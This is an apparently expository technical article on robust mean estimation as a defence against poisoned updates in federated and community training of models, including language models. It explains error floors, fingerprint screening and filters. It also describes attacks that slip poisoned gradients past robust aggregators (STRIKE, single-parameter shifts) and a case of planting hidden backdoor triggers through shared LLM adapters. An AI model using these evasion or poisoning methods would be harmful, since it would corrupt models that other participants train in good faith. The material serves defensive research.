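# Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions and Compressed Fingerprints as a Defence Against Poisoned Training Updates

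## Poisoned contributions, robust averages and update fingerprints

Robust mean estimation is the statistical problem of finding the average of a collection of vectors when an unknown minority of them may be false. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s. It matters to machine learning because many training methods work by averaging very long vectors thousands of times, and in some projects strangers supply some of those vectors. In several recent defences, the defender saves work by computing a short summary of each vector, called a fingerprint, and judging that instead of the whole vector.

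### One round of training

A model is, for present purposes, a list of d numbers, its parameters. In federated learning many parties train one model together while each keeps its own data at home. At the start of a round a server sends the current parameters to n contributors. Each contributor works out from its own data how the parameters ought to change and sends back an update, which is again a vector of d numbers. Often the update is a gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that data rises fastest. The server averages the updates and takes a small step the other way:

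new parameters = old parameters − γ × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here v₁ to vₙ are the updates and γ is the step size. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that training can hardly be safer than the averaging inside it. In the simplest learning problem, where each user's loss is the squared distance between the parameters and that user's vector, the trained model is the average of those vectors. A method that trained safely on every problem would therefore have to estimate averages safely.

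A single contributor can make a plain average equal any value they choose. Suppose three contributors each send a number. Two are honest and send 4 and 5. The third wants the average to be −100, so they send −309, and (4 + 5 − 309) / 3 = −100. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one Byzantine contributor has the same control over any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights, for vectors of any length. A Byzantine contributor is one who may deviate from the protocol in any way and collude with others.

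A robust aggregator is a rule used in place of the plain average to limit this influence. The median is the oldest example. With 4, 5 and −309, it returns 4. The attacker can still move the median, but only between 4 and 5. Since the honest average is 4.5, the largest error they can cause is 0.5. This limit depends on how far apart the honest values are. If they were 4 and 50, the error could reach 23.

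For vectors, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours. They restricted the comparison to near neighbours to guard against colluding attackers. If a rule picks the update closest to all the others, one attacker can send an enormous update that drags the group's centre away, and a second can send an update at the new centre, which the rule then picks.

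### What the attacker may see and change

Any guarantee for a robust aggregator assumes a model of corruption, and two models dominate the literature. Peter Huber's model, from the 1960s, is the milder. Each vector is honest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a distribution the attacker chooses, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the honest distribution and N is the attacker's. The attacker must choose N without seeing the honest vectors.

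*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines the stronger model, in which the adversary inspects all n honest vectors and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary vectors. The fraction ε must stay below one half, since a corrupted majority could pass for the honest data.

Attackers in a training round are slightly weaker than this. Byzantine contributors control only their own updates and cannot delete honest ones, so a guarantee for the stronger model also covers them. It is realistic, however, to assume that they can inspect the other updates. In the open training run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, contributors upload their updates at their own pace to storage whose location every participant can see, so a late uploader may well be able to read the others first. Security researchers usually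 assume an adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence and designs updates around it.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm which withstands an attacker who commits in advance can in principle also withstand one who sees the honest vectors first, provided that it collects a larger sample and runs on a random part of it. For arbitrary replacements, the sample size that their theorem requires grows with the fourth power of the original one and with the square of the number of bits in a single vector. No training round for a model with a billion parameters comes anywhere near that size, so the equivalence offers a server no practical protection, and the server should plan for an attacker who sees the honest vectors.

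### Total variance and largest variance

In the three-number example, the spread of the honest values determined how far the attacker could shift the result. With many parameters, one number no longer fully describes the spread, and much confusion about "dimension-free" defences comes from mixing up two ways of measuring it.

The full description is the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the average, over honest updates, of the deviation in parameter i times the deviation in parameter j. For example, four honest updates to a model with two parameters might be (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is (0, 0). Each parameter has variance (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the product of the two deviations averages (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix therefore has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in the other two.

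The total variance is the sum of the diagonal, called the trace. It equals the average squared distance of an update from the mean, which is 5 here. The largest variance is the variance along the direction in which the updates spread most, and it equals the top eigenvalue of the matrix. In the example, that direction is the line through (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The variance is 4 along this line and 1 at right angles to it. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance, 5 / 4 = 1.25, and is roughly the number of directions in which the updates vary substantially. The four points form a diamond twice as long as it is wide, and its long direction accounts for four fifths of the total variance.

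If each of the d parameters has independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, the total variance is dσ², the largest variance in any direction is σ², and the effective rank is d. For a billion parameters and σ = 0.001, the total variance is 1,000 and the largest is one millionth. A typical honest update is then about 32 units from the mean, but only about 0.001 from it along any single direction fixed beforehand. A false update that lies 32 units away in one direction therefore cannot be distinguished from an honest one by its distance from the mean alone.

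Error bounds based on total variance and on largest variance can thus differ by a factor of √d, about 32,000 in this example. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, 2023) shows that, for honest data with bell-shaped noise, the best achievable error depends on both: total variance governs the sampling noise that exists without any attacker, and largest variance governs the damage from corruption. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum is weaker, since it requires the gradient to be longer than a multiple of √d × σ, the square root of the total variance.

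The spread among honest updates has two causes. One is noise in each contributor's gradient, which shrinks as the contributor uses more examples. The other is heterogeneity, the difference between contributors who hold different data, which remains however many examples they use. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of text completion, where one user ends the sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with Roger Federer and another with Rafael Nadal, and more text from each would not make them agree. This kind of honest disagreement makes it easier for an attacker to hide a poisoned update.

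### Why defenders use fingerprints

A fingerprint summarises an update of d numbers in k numbers, where k is much smaller than d. Some fingerprints are lists of statistics. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses the update's norm, the share of that norm in each layer of the network, the fraction of entries near zero and a few similar figures. Other fingerprints are linear sketches, which are computed by multiplying the update by a k-by-d matrix. Count Sketch, for instance, assigns each entry of the update at random to one of a small number of buckets and adds it there with a random sign.

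One reason to use fingerprints is to save computing time. Krum scores updates by computing the distance between every pair, which takes about n²d operations for n contributors and d parameters. With 100 contributors and a billion parameters, that is 10¹³ operations in every round. Fingerprints of length 1,000 reduce the comparisons to 10⁷ operations, after a single pass over the updates that takes about nd, or 10¹¹, if the fingerprint is quick to compute. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* that no server can do better than nd, because reading the updates already takes that long.

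This reduces computation by a factor of about n, the number of contributors. The reduction is large for a thousand phones but would be modest for the Covenant-72B run, where an average of 17 contributors entered each round. It also doesn't apply to every rule. Mahdavi and colleagues state that the coordinate-wise median also takes on the order of n²d operations, but that rule only has to sort n values for each parameter, which takes closer to nd log n.

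Transmission is often the heavier burden. Some systems have no server, and participants exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, calculate that a participant with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters, small by current standards, receives 72 gigabytes per round before it can reject anyone. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, without compression, ten minutes of exchange per step is enough for a model of at most 600 million parameters. A neighbour's fingerprint arrives almost at once, and the participant can then decide whether to fetch the full model.

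### Screening updates and averaging fingerprints

Defenders use fingerprints in two ways. The first is screening, where the server uses the fingerprints to decide which full updates enter the average, or with what weight. In the method of Zuo and colleagues, for example, the server runs a robust rule on the compressed vectors to get a weight for each contributor, then applies those weights to the original updates. In the second, the server averages the compressed vectors themselves and reconstructs a full-length step from the result. Rangwala and colleagues describe this as the difference between sketching what a system compares and sketching what it transmits.

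A toy example shows why the distinction matters. Each update has two numbers, and its fingerprint is their sum. Nine honest contributors send (1, 1), with fingerprint 2. An attacker sends (1001, −999), whose fingerprint is also 2. A server that screens updates by fingerprint accepts the attacker's full update, and the average becomes (101, −99).

A server that averages the fingerprints is immune to this trick, because the hidden thousand never reaches the model. The server has only the number 2, from which it has to guess an update of two numbers, and (1, 1) is a sensible guess. But if all ten contributors are honest and send (3, −1), the fingerprint and the guess are the same as before, so the server loses part of what the contributors computed even with no attacker. Averaging fingerprints therefore keeps out harm that screening can admit because it doesn't change the fingerprint, but it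 also loses honest information. An attacker can still manipulate the k numbers that the server does use.

### Who accepts updates from outsiders

The threat exists only where outsiders may send updates, and most large models are not trained that way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 governance paper, distinguishes large computing companies that spread one training run over several of their own sites from communities that train together over the internet. In the first case, one owner controls every machine that sends updates. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest community runs had used about a thousand times less computing power than the leading models at the time. It thought frontier companies were unlikely to adopt the method because they can afford more efficient data centres.

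Community runs nonetheless exist and are growing. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, took updates from at least 70 participants whom nobody had approved in advance. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The other main case is federated fine-tuning, in which organisations jointly adapt an existing model to their needs. Participants often exchange only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, so d is smaller, but the exposure is similar. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant, by poisoning its own model, can plant a hidden trigger in the adapters of others who have never seen a poisoned example.

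Companies that train in their own data centres still take in outside data, such as web pages and users' conversations, which an attacker can poison. This gives the attacker a narrower channel than sending updates directly, because every poisoned dataset produces some gradient, and in any one round the attacker could have sent that gradient instead. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients, but it covers linear and logistic regression under convexity assumptions, not language models.

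Theory has not yet settled how much protection projects can expect when they take updates from strangers. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices, lists it as an open question whether the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees at the scale of language models. It is also unclear whether judging each update by a fingerprint of k numbers instead of d lowers the error, raises it or leaves it unchanged. The error here is the distance between the vector that the server adopts and the average of the honest updates under the strongest possible attack, with the number of contributors n, the corrupted fraction ε and the covariance of the honest updates held fixed.

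## The error that no estimator can avoid

The strongest possible attack sets a minimum error that no aggregation rule can avoid. Suppose 100 contributors each send one number to a server, which knows that at most one of them is an attacker. Ninety-nine send 0 and one sends 10. The honest average is 0.1 if everyone is honest, and 0 if the contributor who sent 10 is the attacker. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

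### Two populations, one set of data

The general argument works the same way. Take two populations of honest updates with different means, μ₁ and μ₂. Suppose an attacker can corrupt either one so that the server ends up with data from the same distribution Y. For any vector m the server returns, the distances from m to μ₁ and μ₂ add up to at least the distance between μ₁ and μ₂, so one of the two errors is at least half that distance. Collecting more updates doesn't help, because they would only improve the server's estimate of Y.

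Total variation distance measures how different the two populations are, as the share of one that would have to change to turn it into the other. In Huber's model, where the attacker only adds false updates, *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) puts the limit on this distance at ε/(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. The limit is higher for an attacker who can also replace honest updates. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) sets out the argument for populations up to 2ε apart: the attacker turns either of them into an even mixture of the two, which lies within ε of each.

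The size of the floor depends on what the server may assume about honest updates. Suppose it may assume only that their variance is at most σ². *Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* (2023) uses the following pair:

- In the first population, every update is 0. The mean is 0.
- In the second, a share ε of the updates equals σ/√ε and the rest are 0. The mean is ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, and the variance is σ² − εσ², just under the limit.

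If the first population is the true one, the attacker sends σ/√ε, which makes the data look like the second. If the second is the true one, the attacker behaves like everyone else. The data look the same in both cases, so the server's error must be at least σ√ε/2 in one of them. The example with 100 contributors is this construction with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

The proof works in one dimension, and it extends to longer vectors if the populations differ in a single entry and agree in all the others. The error floor is therefore the same for a model with one parameter as for one with a trillion, as long as σ² is the largest variance in any direction.

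The construction relies on rare, very large honest updates. A rule can exclude the attacker's updates only by discarding these as well, which loses honest information. If the honest updates have a bounded fourth moment as well as a bounded variance, the unavoidable error falls from order ε^(1/2) to order ε^(3/4), and it approaches order ε as the conditions on them get stricter.

For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the floor is of order εσ. Two bell curves with standard deviation σ whose centres are a small distance δ apart differ in about 0.4 × δ/σ of their area. The attacker can hide a difference of about ε, so δ can be as large as about 2.5εσ, and the server's error is at least half of that. With ε = 0.01, the floor is about 0.0125σ, a quarter of the 0.05σ in the bounded-variance case.

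Diakonikolas and Kane state the Gaussian floor for every dimension and show that both rates are attainable, so the floors cannot be raised. Their estimator finds a robust mean along a huge number of directions and combines the results. It is impractical for a server because it needs a number of updates at least proportional to d and its running time grows exponentially with d.

Neither floor contains d, but the full error does. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, give the best achievable squared error for Gaussian data, up to constant factors, as the larger of two terms:

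σ²d / (n(1 − 2ε))  and  σ²ε² × log(e / (1 − 2ε))

The first part of the error is sampling noise, which shrinks as contributors join. Corruption increases this noise by reducing the effective number of contributors from n to n(1 − 2ε), as if each false update cancelled an honest one. The second part is the floor, which stays the same as n grows and rises only slowly with ε, even when ε is close to one half.

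### A bound for contributors who disagree

These results treat honest updates as random draws from one population. El-Mhamdi and colleagues drop that assumption. In their theorem, honest users may hold any vectors of length at most Δ, and the server has to estimate the average of those vectors. Let f be the number of attackers among n users, and let u be a vector of length 1. Suppose the server receives n − f copies of −Δu and f copies of +Δu.

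Perhaps the f users who sent +Δu are the attackers. The honest average is then −Δu. But the attackers may instead be f of the users who sent −Δu. In that case the honest users are the remaining n − 2f who sent −Δu and the f who sent +Δu, and their average is

−Δu + (2f / (n − f)) × Δu.

The two possible averages are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, so the server's estimate is off by at least fΔ/(n − f) in one of the two cases. For example, with ten users, one attacker and Δ = 9, the server receives nine values of −9 and one of +9. The honest average is −9 if the attacker sent the +9, and −7 if the attacker sent one of the −9s, so any estimate is off by at least 1 in one of the cases.

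El-Mhamdi and colleagues then work through an example in which one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters. They take Δ to be about √d, which is 10⁶, so the error is at least 10⁶/999, or about 1,000, and the squared error is at least 10⁶. They conclude that little can be guaranteed about any estimate of the mean in a large model.

### What the trillion-parameter example assumes

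The proof does not use the number of parameters, d, which affects the error floor only through the assumption that Δ grows like √d. That assumption is reasonable if the typical size of each entry stays the same as models grow. If the server first shrinks every update to a length of at most 1, the same proof gives a floor of about 0.001 for a model of any size.

The honest updates in the example have length 10⁶, and their average is nearly as long, so an error of 1,000 moves the result by about a thousandth of its length. That fraction is about the same as the attackers' share of the users. The damage is modest early in training, when honest updates mostly agree. Later, the honest updates may largely cancel out, and a thousandth of one user's update can then be large compared with the average of all of them.

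The other assumption is that honest disagreement can lie along a single direction. In the second case, one honest user in a thousand sends the exact opposite of what everyone else sends. The standard deviation is then about 63,000 along u and zero in every other direction. Setting σ = 63,000 and ε = 0.001 in the formula σ√ε/2 again gives about 1,000, so the theorem is the bounded-variance example in different units, with a very large σ.

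Now suppose that honest updates are still about 10⁶ long but have independent noise of variance 1 in each of the 10¹² entries, so the largest variance in any direction is only 1. The floor due to corruption drops from 1,000 to about 0.016 if the server can assume only bounded variance, and to about 0.001 if the noise is Gaussian. The new floor is of order √ε or less, with no factor of √d.

This describes only the corruption floor, which is much smaller than the sampling noise when there are few contributors. With 1,000 contributors, the average of the updates lies about 32,000 from the population mean even if everyone is honest. One attacker who sends an ordinary-looking vector of noise moves the plain average about 1,000 away from the honest one, and the server can't tell which of the thousand vectors to remove. Unlike the floor, this shift shrinks as the number of contributors grows. If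 a thousand out of a million contributors send independent noise, the shift is about 32, whereas in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' construction it would still be 1,000.

Much therefore depends on the differences between honest users. Users complete the same sentence differently, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues give three other reasons to expect large differences in language data. Software can often identify the author of a message from its style. Each user also has far less data than the model has parameters. With m examples and independent noise, a user's gradient typically lies σ√(d/m) from the value that unlimited data would give. Finally, the lengths of gradients on language data follow a power law, so a few are very large.

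These reasons support different parts of the argument. The shortage of data explains why updates may be as long as √d, but the paper's calculation spreads that noise evenly over all d directions, which gives the low floor. The high floor requires a minority of honest users to differ from the rest in the same way. Polarised opinions or a minority language could cause this, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the variation in real updates lies along a few shared directions. The paper does acknowledge that its argument depends on heterogeneity, and it cites proofs that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and every user has plenty of data from the same distribution.

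### Tight bounds for training

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that when f of n contributors are attackers, no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. With 10 attackers among 100 contributors, the factor is 1/8, so the error can reach about 35% of the typical honest distance. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before a robust rule runs, achieves an error of the same order, so the bound is close to the best possible.

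The average squared distance is the total variance, but the bound does not show that total variance sets the minimum error in general. The worst case again has f updates at one point and the rest at another, so all the variation lies on one line, where total variance and largest variance are equal. If the variation is spread over many directions, an error this large may or may not be avoidable.

A training run repeats the averaging many times, and the disagreement between contributors changes along the way. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe it with two numbers, G and B. They assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most

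G² + B² × (squared length of the mean gradient).

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best parameters, where the mean gradient is zero. B allows for more disagreement further away, as happens even in ordinary linear regression. For smooth loss functions with curvature of at least μ, they prove that the final loss of any algorithm can exceed the minimum by at least

(1 / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

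The denominator reaches zero when the corrupted fraction is 1/(2 + B²), and at or above this fraction no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error. The limit is the familiar one half when B = 0 and one quarter when B² = 2. The proof again compares two cases that the server can't tell apart. Two groups of f contributors have losses minimized at different parameters, and either group may be the false one. The losses of the remaining contributors depend only weakly on the parameters. The weaker this dependence, the further apart the two groups' minima can be.

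In an experiment on handwritten digit recognition, ten honest contributors each held images of a single digit, and up to nine attackers sent reversed gradients. Four robust rules, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the total. That fits the theory, although the data split was the most extreme possible and the researchers could estimate G and B only roughly.

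*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) shows that if contributors send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, the error due to noise fades as training continues. The error due to heterogeneity remains, and the paper proves that this is unavoidable with or without momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) finds the same leftover error term for Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes the momentum before each step. Tuning the step size or the momentum doesn't remove it. The known lower bounds measure error differently, so it is not yet proved that Muon's term is as small as it could be.

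### Hiding among skewed gradients

The constructions in these proofs are artificial, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found something similar in real training. They divided image data unevenly among 100 contributors and plotted the honest gradients. Many formed a dense cluster to one side of the honest average, and the rest were scattered further away. Most robust rules favour dense groups, so their estimates are biased towards the cluster even before anyone attacks.

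Their attack, STRIKE, uses this. The attacker, who can see the honest gradients, computes the direction from their mean to their coordinate-wise median and selects the n − 2f honest gradients that lie furthest in that direction. The attacker then places the f false gradients among them, as far from the honest average as possible without standing out. The server receives a compact group of n − f updates and f outliers, and rejects the outliers, all of which are honest. This is the second case in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof, with a cluster in place of identical copies.

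The table gives the trained model's percentage accuracy under STRIKE and under the most damaging of six earlier attacks. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. The DnC defence looks for outliers along the direction of largest variance.

| Defence | FEMNIST, earlier attack | FEMNIST, STRIKE | CIFAR-10, earlier attack | CIFAR-10, STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
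| DnC | 75.4 | 17.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 62.1 | 22.1 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 58.4 | 55.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 |

With a fifth of contributors corrupted, DnC went from the strongest of these defences on FEMNIST to the weakest. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE did little more damage than earlier attacks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to milder skew. STRIKE's advantage also shrank when they gave contributors more similar data. On a set of photographs from ImageNet, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, DnC reached only 38.9% accuracy under STRIKE, against 53.7% under the worst of the earlier attacks tested. These results show that disagreement among honest contributors with real data can be lopsided in the way an attacker needs, but not how close any of these defences came to the theoretical floor.

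### A weaker attacker

The floor exists because corrupted contributors may send anything. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, study a more restricted attacker, who can choose the centre of each false update but must add random noise from the same distribution as in the honest ones. For Gaussian noise and many other kinds, the error can then approach zero as the number of updates grows.

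Huber's attacker hides the difference between two bell curves by adding data whose distribution exactly fills the gaps between them. An attacker who can add only shifted copies of the curve can't do this. Under this restriction, the data consist of known noise added to a set of centres, and at least a share 1 − ε of those centres equal the true mean. An estimator can use Fourier analysis to divide out the noise and find where most of the centres lie. The method fails for the few kinds of noise whose Fourier transform is zero beyond some frequency, because such noise erases the detail that the estimator needs.

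For Gaussian noise, the required number of updates is proportional to d and grows exponentially with (ε/η)², where η is the target error in units of σ. Halving the target therefore quadruples the exponent. The estimator also has to know the shape of the honest noise. A Byzantine contributor has no reason to obey the restriction, so the result offers little protection against a deliberate attack. It may be useful when contributors run the correct software on unrepresentative data, if their gradients are about as noisy as everyone else's.

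### Why a fingerprint cannot lower the floor

A defence based on fingerprints returns a vector that is a function of the updates, so the bounds above apply however many steps it involves. If the server receives identical updates in two cases, it computes identical fingerprints and makes the same decision. Choosing the sketch at random does not avoid this error, because each sketch has the same probability in both cases, and the average error in at least one of them is at least half the gap. Fingerprints cannot lower the minimum error and may raise it, since different updates can have the same fingerprint.

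Fingerprints could still reduce a server's error in practice. The floor limits even the best possible estimator, and the error of fast rules such as the coordinate-wise median can be √d times the floor. A defence that uses fingerprints might come closer to the floor than the rule it replaces.

A server can get below the floor only if it has information that differs between the two cases. If it receives 99 zeros and a single 10, it needs to know whether an honest contributor might send 10. It could learn this from a clean dataset of its own, if that dataset also represents the one honest contributor in a hundred who is unlike the others. Ruan and colleagues leave such defences out of their analysis because they depend on clean data that servers often don't have. A fingerprint that measures how well each update agrees with trusted data may therefore get below the floor, but the advantage comes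 from the trusted data, which a server could also use to judge the full updates.

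## How the number of parameters enters the error

The lower bound on the error does not depend on the number of parameters, d, but the error of a working defence usually does. There are three possible causes. The server's rule may let small errors add up over many parameters, there may be too few contributors to tell an attack from ordinary noise, or the best rules may take too long to run.

### Small errors in every parameter

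Suppose the honest values of each parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and one update in a hundred is false (ε = 0.01). If the false updates have a high value for some parameter, the coordinate-wise median returns the 50.5th percentile of the honest values instead of the 50th, which is about 0.0127σ too high. For a single number, this is close to the lowest possible error of about 0.0125σ.

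However, the attacker can do the same to every parameter at once. Squared errors add up over the parameters, so the total error is 0.0127σ × √d. With a billion parameters that is about 400σ, while the floor is still 0.0125σ. Diakonikolas and Kane give the general result that the coordinate-wise median can be off by order εσ√d, even with unlimited data.

A false update that exceeds the honest mean by σ in every parameter is enough for this attack, and it lies σ√d from the mean, as far away as a typical honest update. The attack moves the plain average by 0.01 × σ√d, or about 316σ, so the median does slightly worse than no defence. The median is still useful against false updates farther from the mean, because they can't move it more than about 400σ.

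The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, has a similar weakness. Each update pulls this point towards itself with equal strength, however far away it is. If a share ε of the updates pull in one direction, the point moves until the honest updates balance them. But the honest updates lie σ√d away in all directions, so a shift of length s tilts each of their pulls back by only about s/(σ√d). The pulls balance when s is about εσ√d, which is again more than 300σ in the example.

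Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested this kind of attack on simulated data in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. They put the false points in a tight cluster at the same distance from the mean as the honest ones. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all had errors close to that of the plain average, and seemed to do worse than it when corruption was heavy.

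These weaknesses are easy to overlook because the median and the trimmed mean have strong guarantees in other respects. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved that for certain loss functions, training with either rule can reach the best possible error rate in terms of the number of contributors, the number of examples each one holds and the corrupted fraction. They left d out of their main rates and noted that the dependence on d might not be optimal.

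### One large error hidden in a distance

Krum and similar rules compare whole updates by distance, which does not show whether two updates differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker takes the average of the honest updates, adds a number γ to a single parameter and sends the result.

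Two honest updates with independent noise are typically σ√(2d) apart. The attacker's update has none of that noise, so its squared distance from an honest update is about dσ² + γ². If γ is at most σ√d, the attacker's update is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.001, the attacker can therefore shift one parameter by about 32, when honest values of that parameter vary by about 0.001.

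If all f corrupted contributors send the same vector, that vector can be farther from the honest updates and still be selected. The copies are at distance zero from one another, which improves their scores under Krum and under the medoid, a rule that picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, because a gradient computed from ordinary data is a good enough starting point.

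El Mhamdi and colleagues found the attack highly effective on two image-recognition tasks. This result is consistent with the proofs that training with Krum converges, because a neural network has many sets of parameters at which training can settle, and the attack steers training to a bad one.

The paper also considers a more thorough search, which examines every group of n − f updates and averages the most compact one. Because this rule still relies on distance, the attacker can still shift the average by an amount that grows with √d. With 57 contributors and 27 attackers, there are also about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, which would take more than five months to check at a billion per second. If the server instead compares updates by their largest difference in any one parameter, the attacker can shift all the parameters at once by about that much.

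Their remedy, Bulyan, combines the two kinds of rule. It applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to the median, which excludes a value of 32 among values near 0.001. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 contributors, so with 100 of them it tolerates 24 attackers. Its guarantee limits the error in any single parameter to about the ordinary spread σ of that parameter. This rules out the large error in a single parameter that the attack relied on, but errors of about σ in all d parameters would still add up to σ√d.

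### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

The solution is to stop trying to identify every false update. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that if false updates lie at ordinary distances in random directions, they largely cancel out and do little harm. To move the average far, many of them must lie in a similar direction, which detectably increases the variance in that direction.

Suppose that a share ε of the updates is false and moves the average by a distance s along some direction. The false updates must lie about s/ε away in that direction on average, so they add at least about ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance there. If ε = 0.01 and the variance should be σ², a shift of σ requires false updates about 100σ away, which add 100σ² to the variance. A shift of 0.1σ doubles the variance. A shift of 0.01σ does little damage and raises the variance by only 1%, which is hard to notice.

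The spectral filter turns this into a procedure:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the updates.
2. Find the direction of largest variance.
3. If the variance along it is no larger than honest updates could produce, return the average.
4. Otherwise, remove or downweight the updates that lie furthest out along that direction, and start again with the rest.

Step 4 will sometimes remove honest updates, so the filter needs a cutoff that removes more false updates than honest ones. If honest noise is Gaussian, the server can compare the share of updates beyond each distance with the share expected under a bell curve, and remove the updates beyond a distance where that share is far too high. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that more than two thirds of the removed updates are then false. If the server knows only a limit on the variance, it can remove updates at random, with probability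 proportional to their squared distance along the direction. On average, this removes at least as many false updates as honest ones. The server always removes the most extreme update, so the procedure must end.

The guarantee requires the honest updates to be stable, meaning that removing any fraction ε of them barely changes their mean and variance in any direction. If they are stable, the error has no factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. The error is of order σε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian noise with a known covariance, and of order σ√ε if the server knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.02σ and 0.1σ, ignoring constant factors.

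Other algorithms reach the same accuracy. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) give each data point a weight and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the largest variance as small as possible. The problem is not convex, but they prove that every point where the descent can come to rest gives a nearly optimal mean, so it cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The method is simple but slow. In Anderson and Phillips's tests with 500 points in 500 dimensions, a version of it took 82 seconds, while a filter took 0.2 seconds.

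Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested the filter on simulated data with a tenth of the points corrupted. As they raised the number of dimensions from 100 to 400, the errors of the geometric median and of simple pruning grew, but the filter's error remained almost equal to that of the honest points' average. The filter needed tuning, because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

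They also ran the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, to which they had added false points. It removed most of these, but also some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey. In a training round, the filter could also remove a contributor whose data is honest but unusual.

### Too few contributors to recognise an attack

The simulations used 1,000 points per dimension, or 400,000 points for 400 dimensions. No training round comes close to that ratio. Covenant-72B, for example, averaged 17 contributors per round for 72 billion parameters.

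The filter's theoretical guarantee also requires many updates: about d/ε² in the Gaussian case and about d/ε in the bounded-variance case, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a billion parameters and ε = 0.01, the smaller figure is 10¹¹, or about twelve times the world's population. A better proof could not avoid this, because even without attackers, the average of n updates lies about √(total variance / n) from the population mean. For independent noise this distance is σ√(d/n), so reducing it to σ√ε takes at least d/ε updates.

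More examples per contributor reduce the sampling noise and the effect of corruption by the same factor, so the average becomes more accurate but an attack is no easier to recognise.

With few contributors, honest updates look like outliers. If 100 honest updates each have a billion parameters and σ = 1, each update is about 31,623 long and nearly at right angles to the others. Along the direction of any one update, that update therefore lies about 31,623 from the mean, while the other 99 lie close to it. The variance along this line is about 31,623² / 100 = 10⁷, which gives a standard deviation of about 3,162, although the true standard deviation is 1. A filter calibrated to a standard deviation of 1 will detect an apparent attack in every direction it examines.

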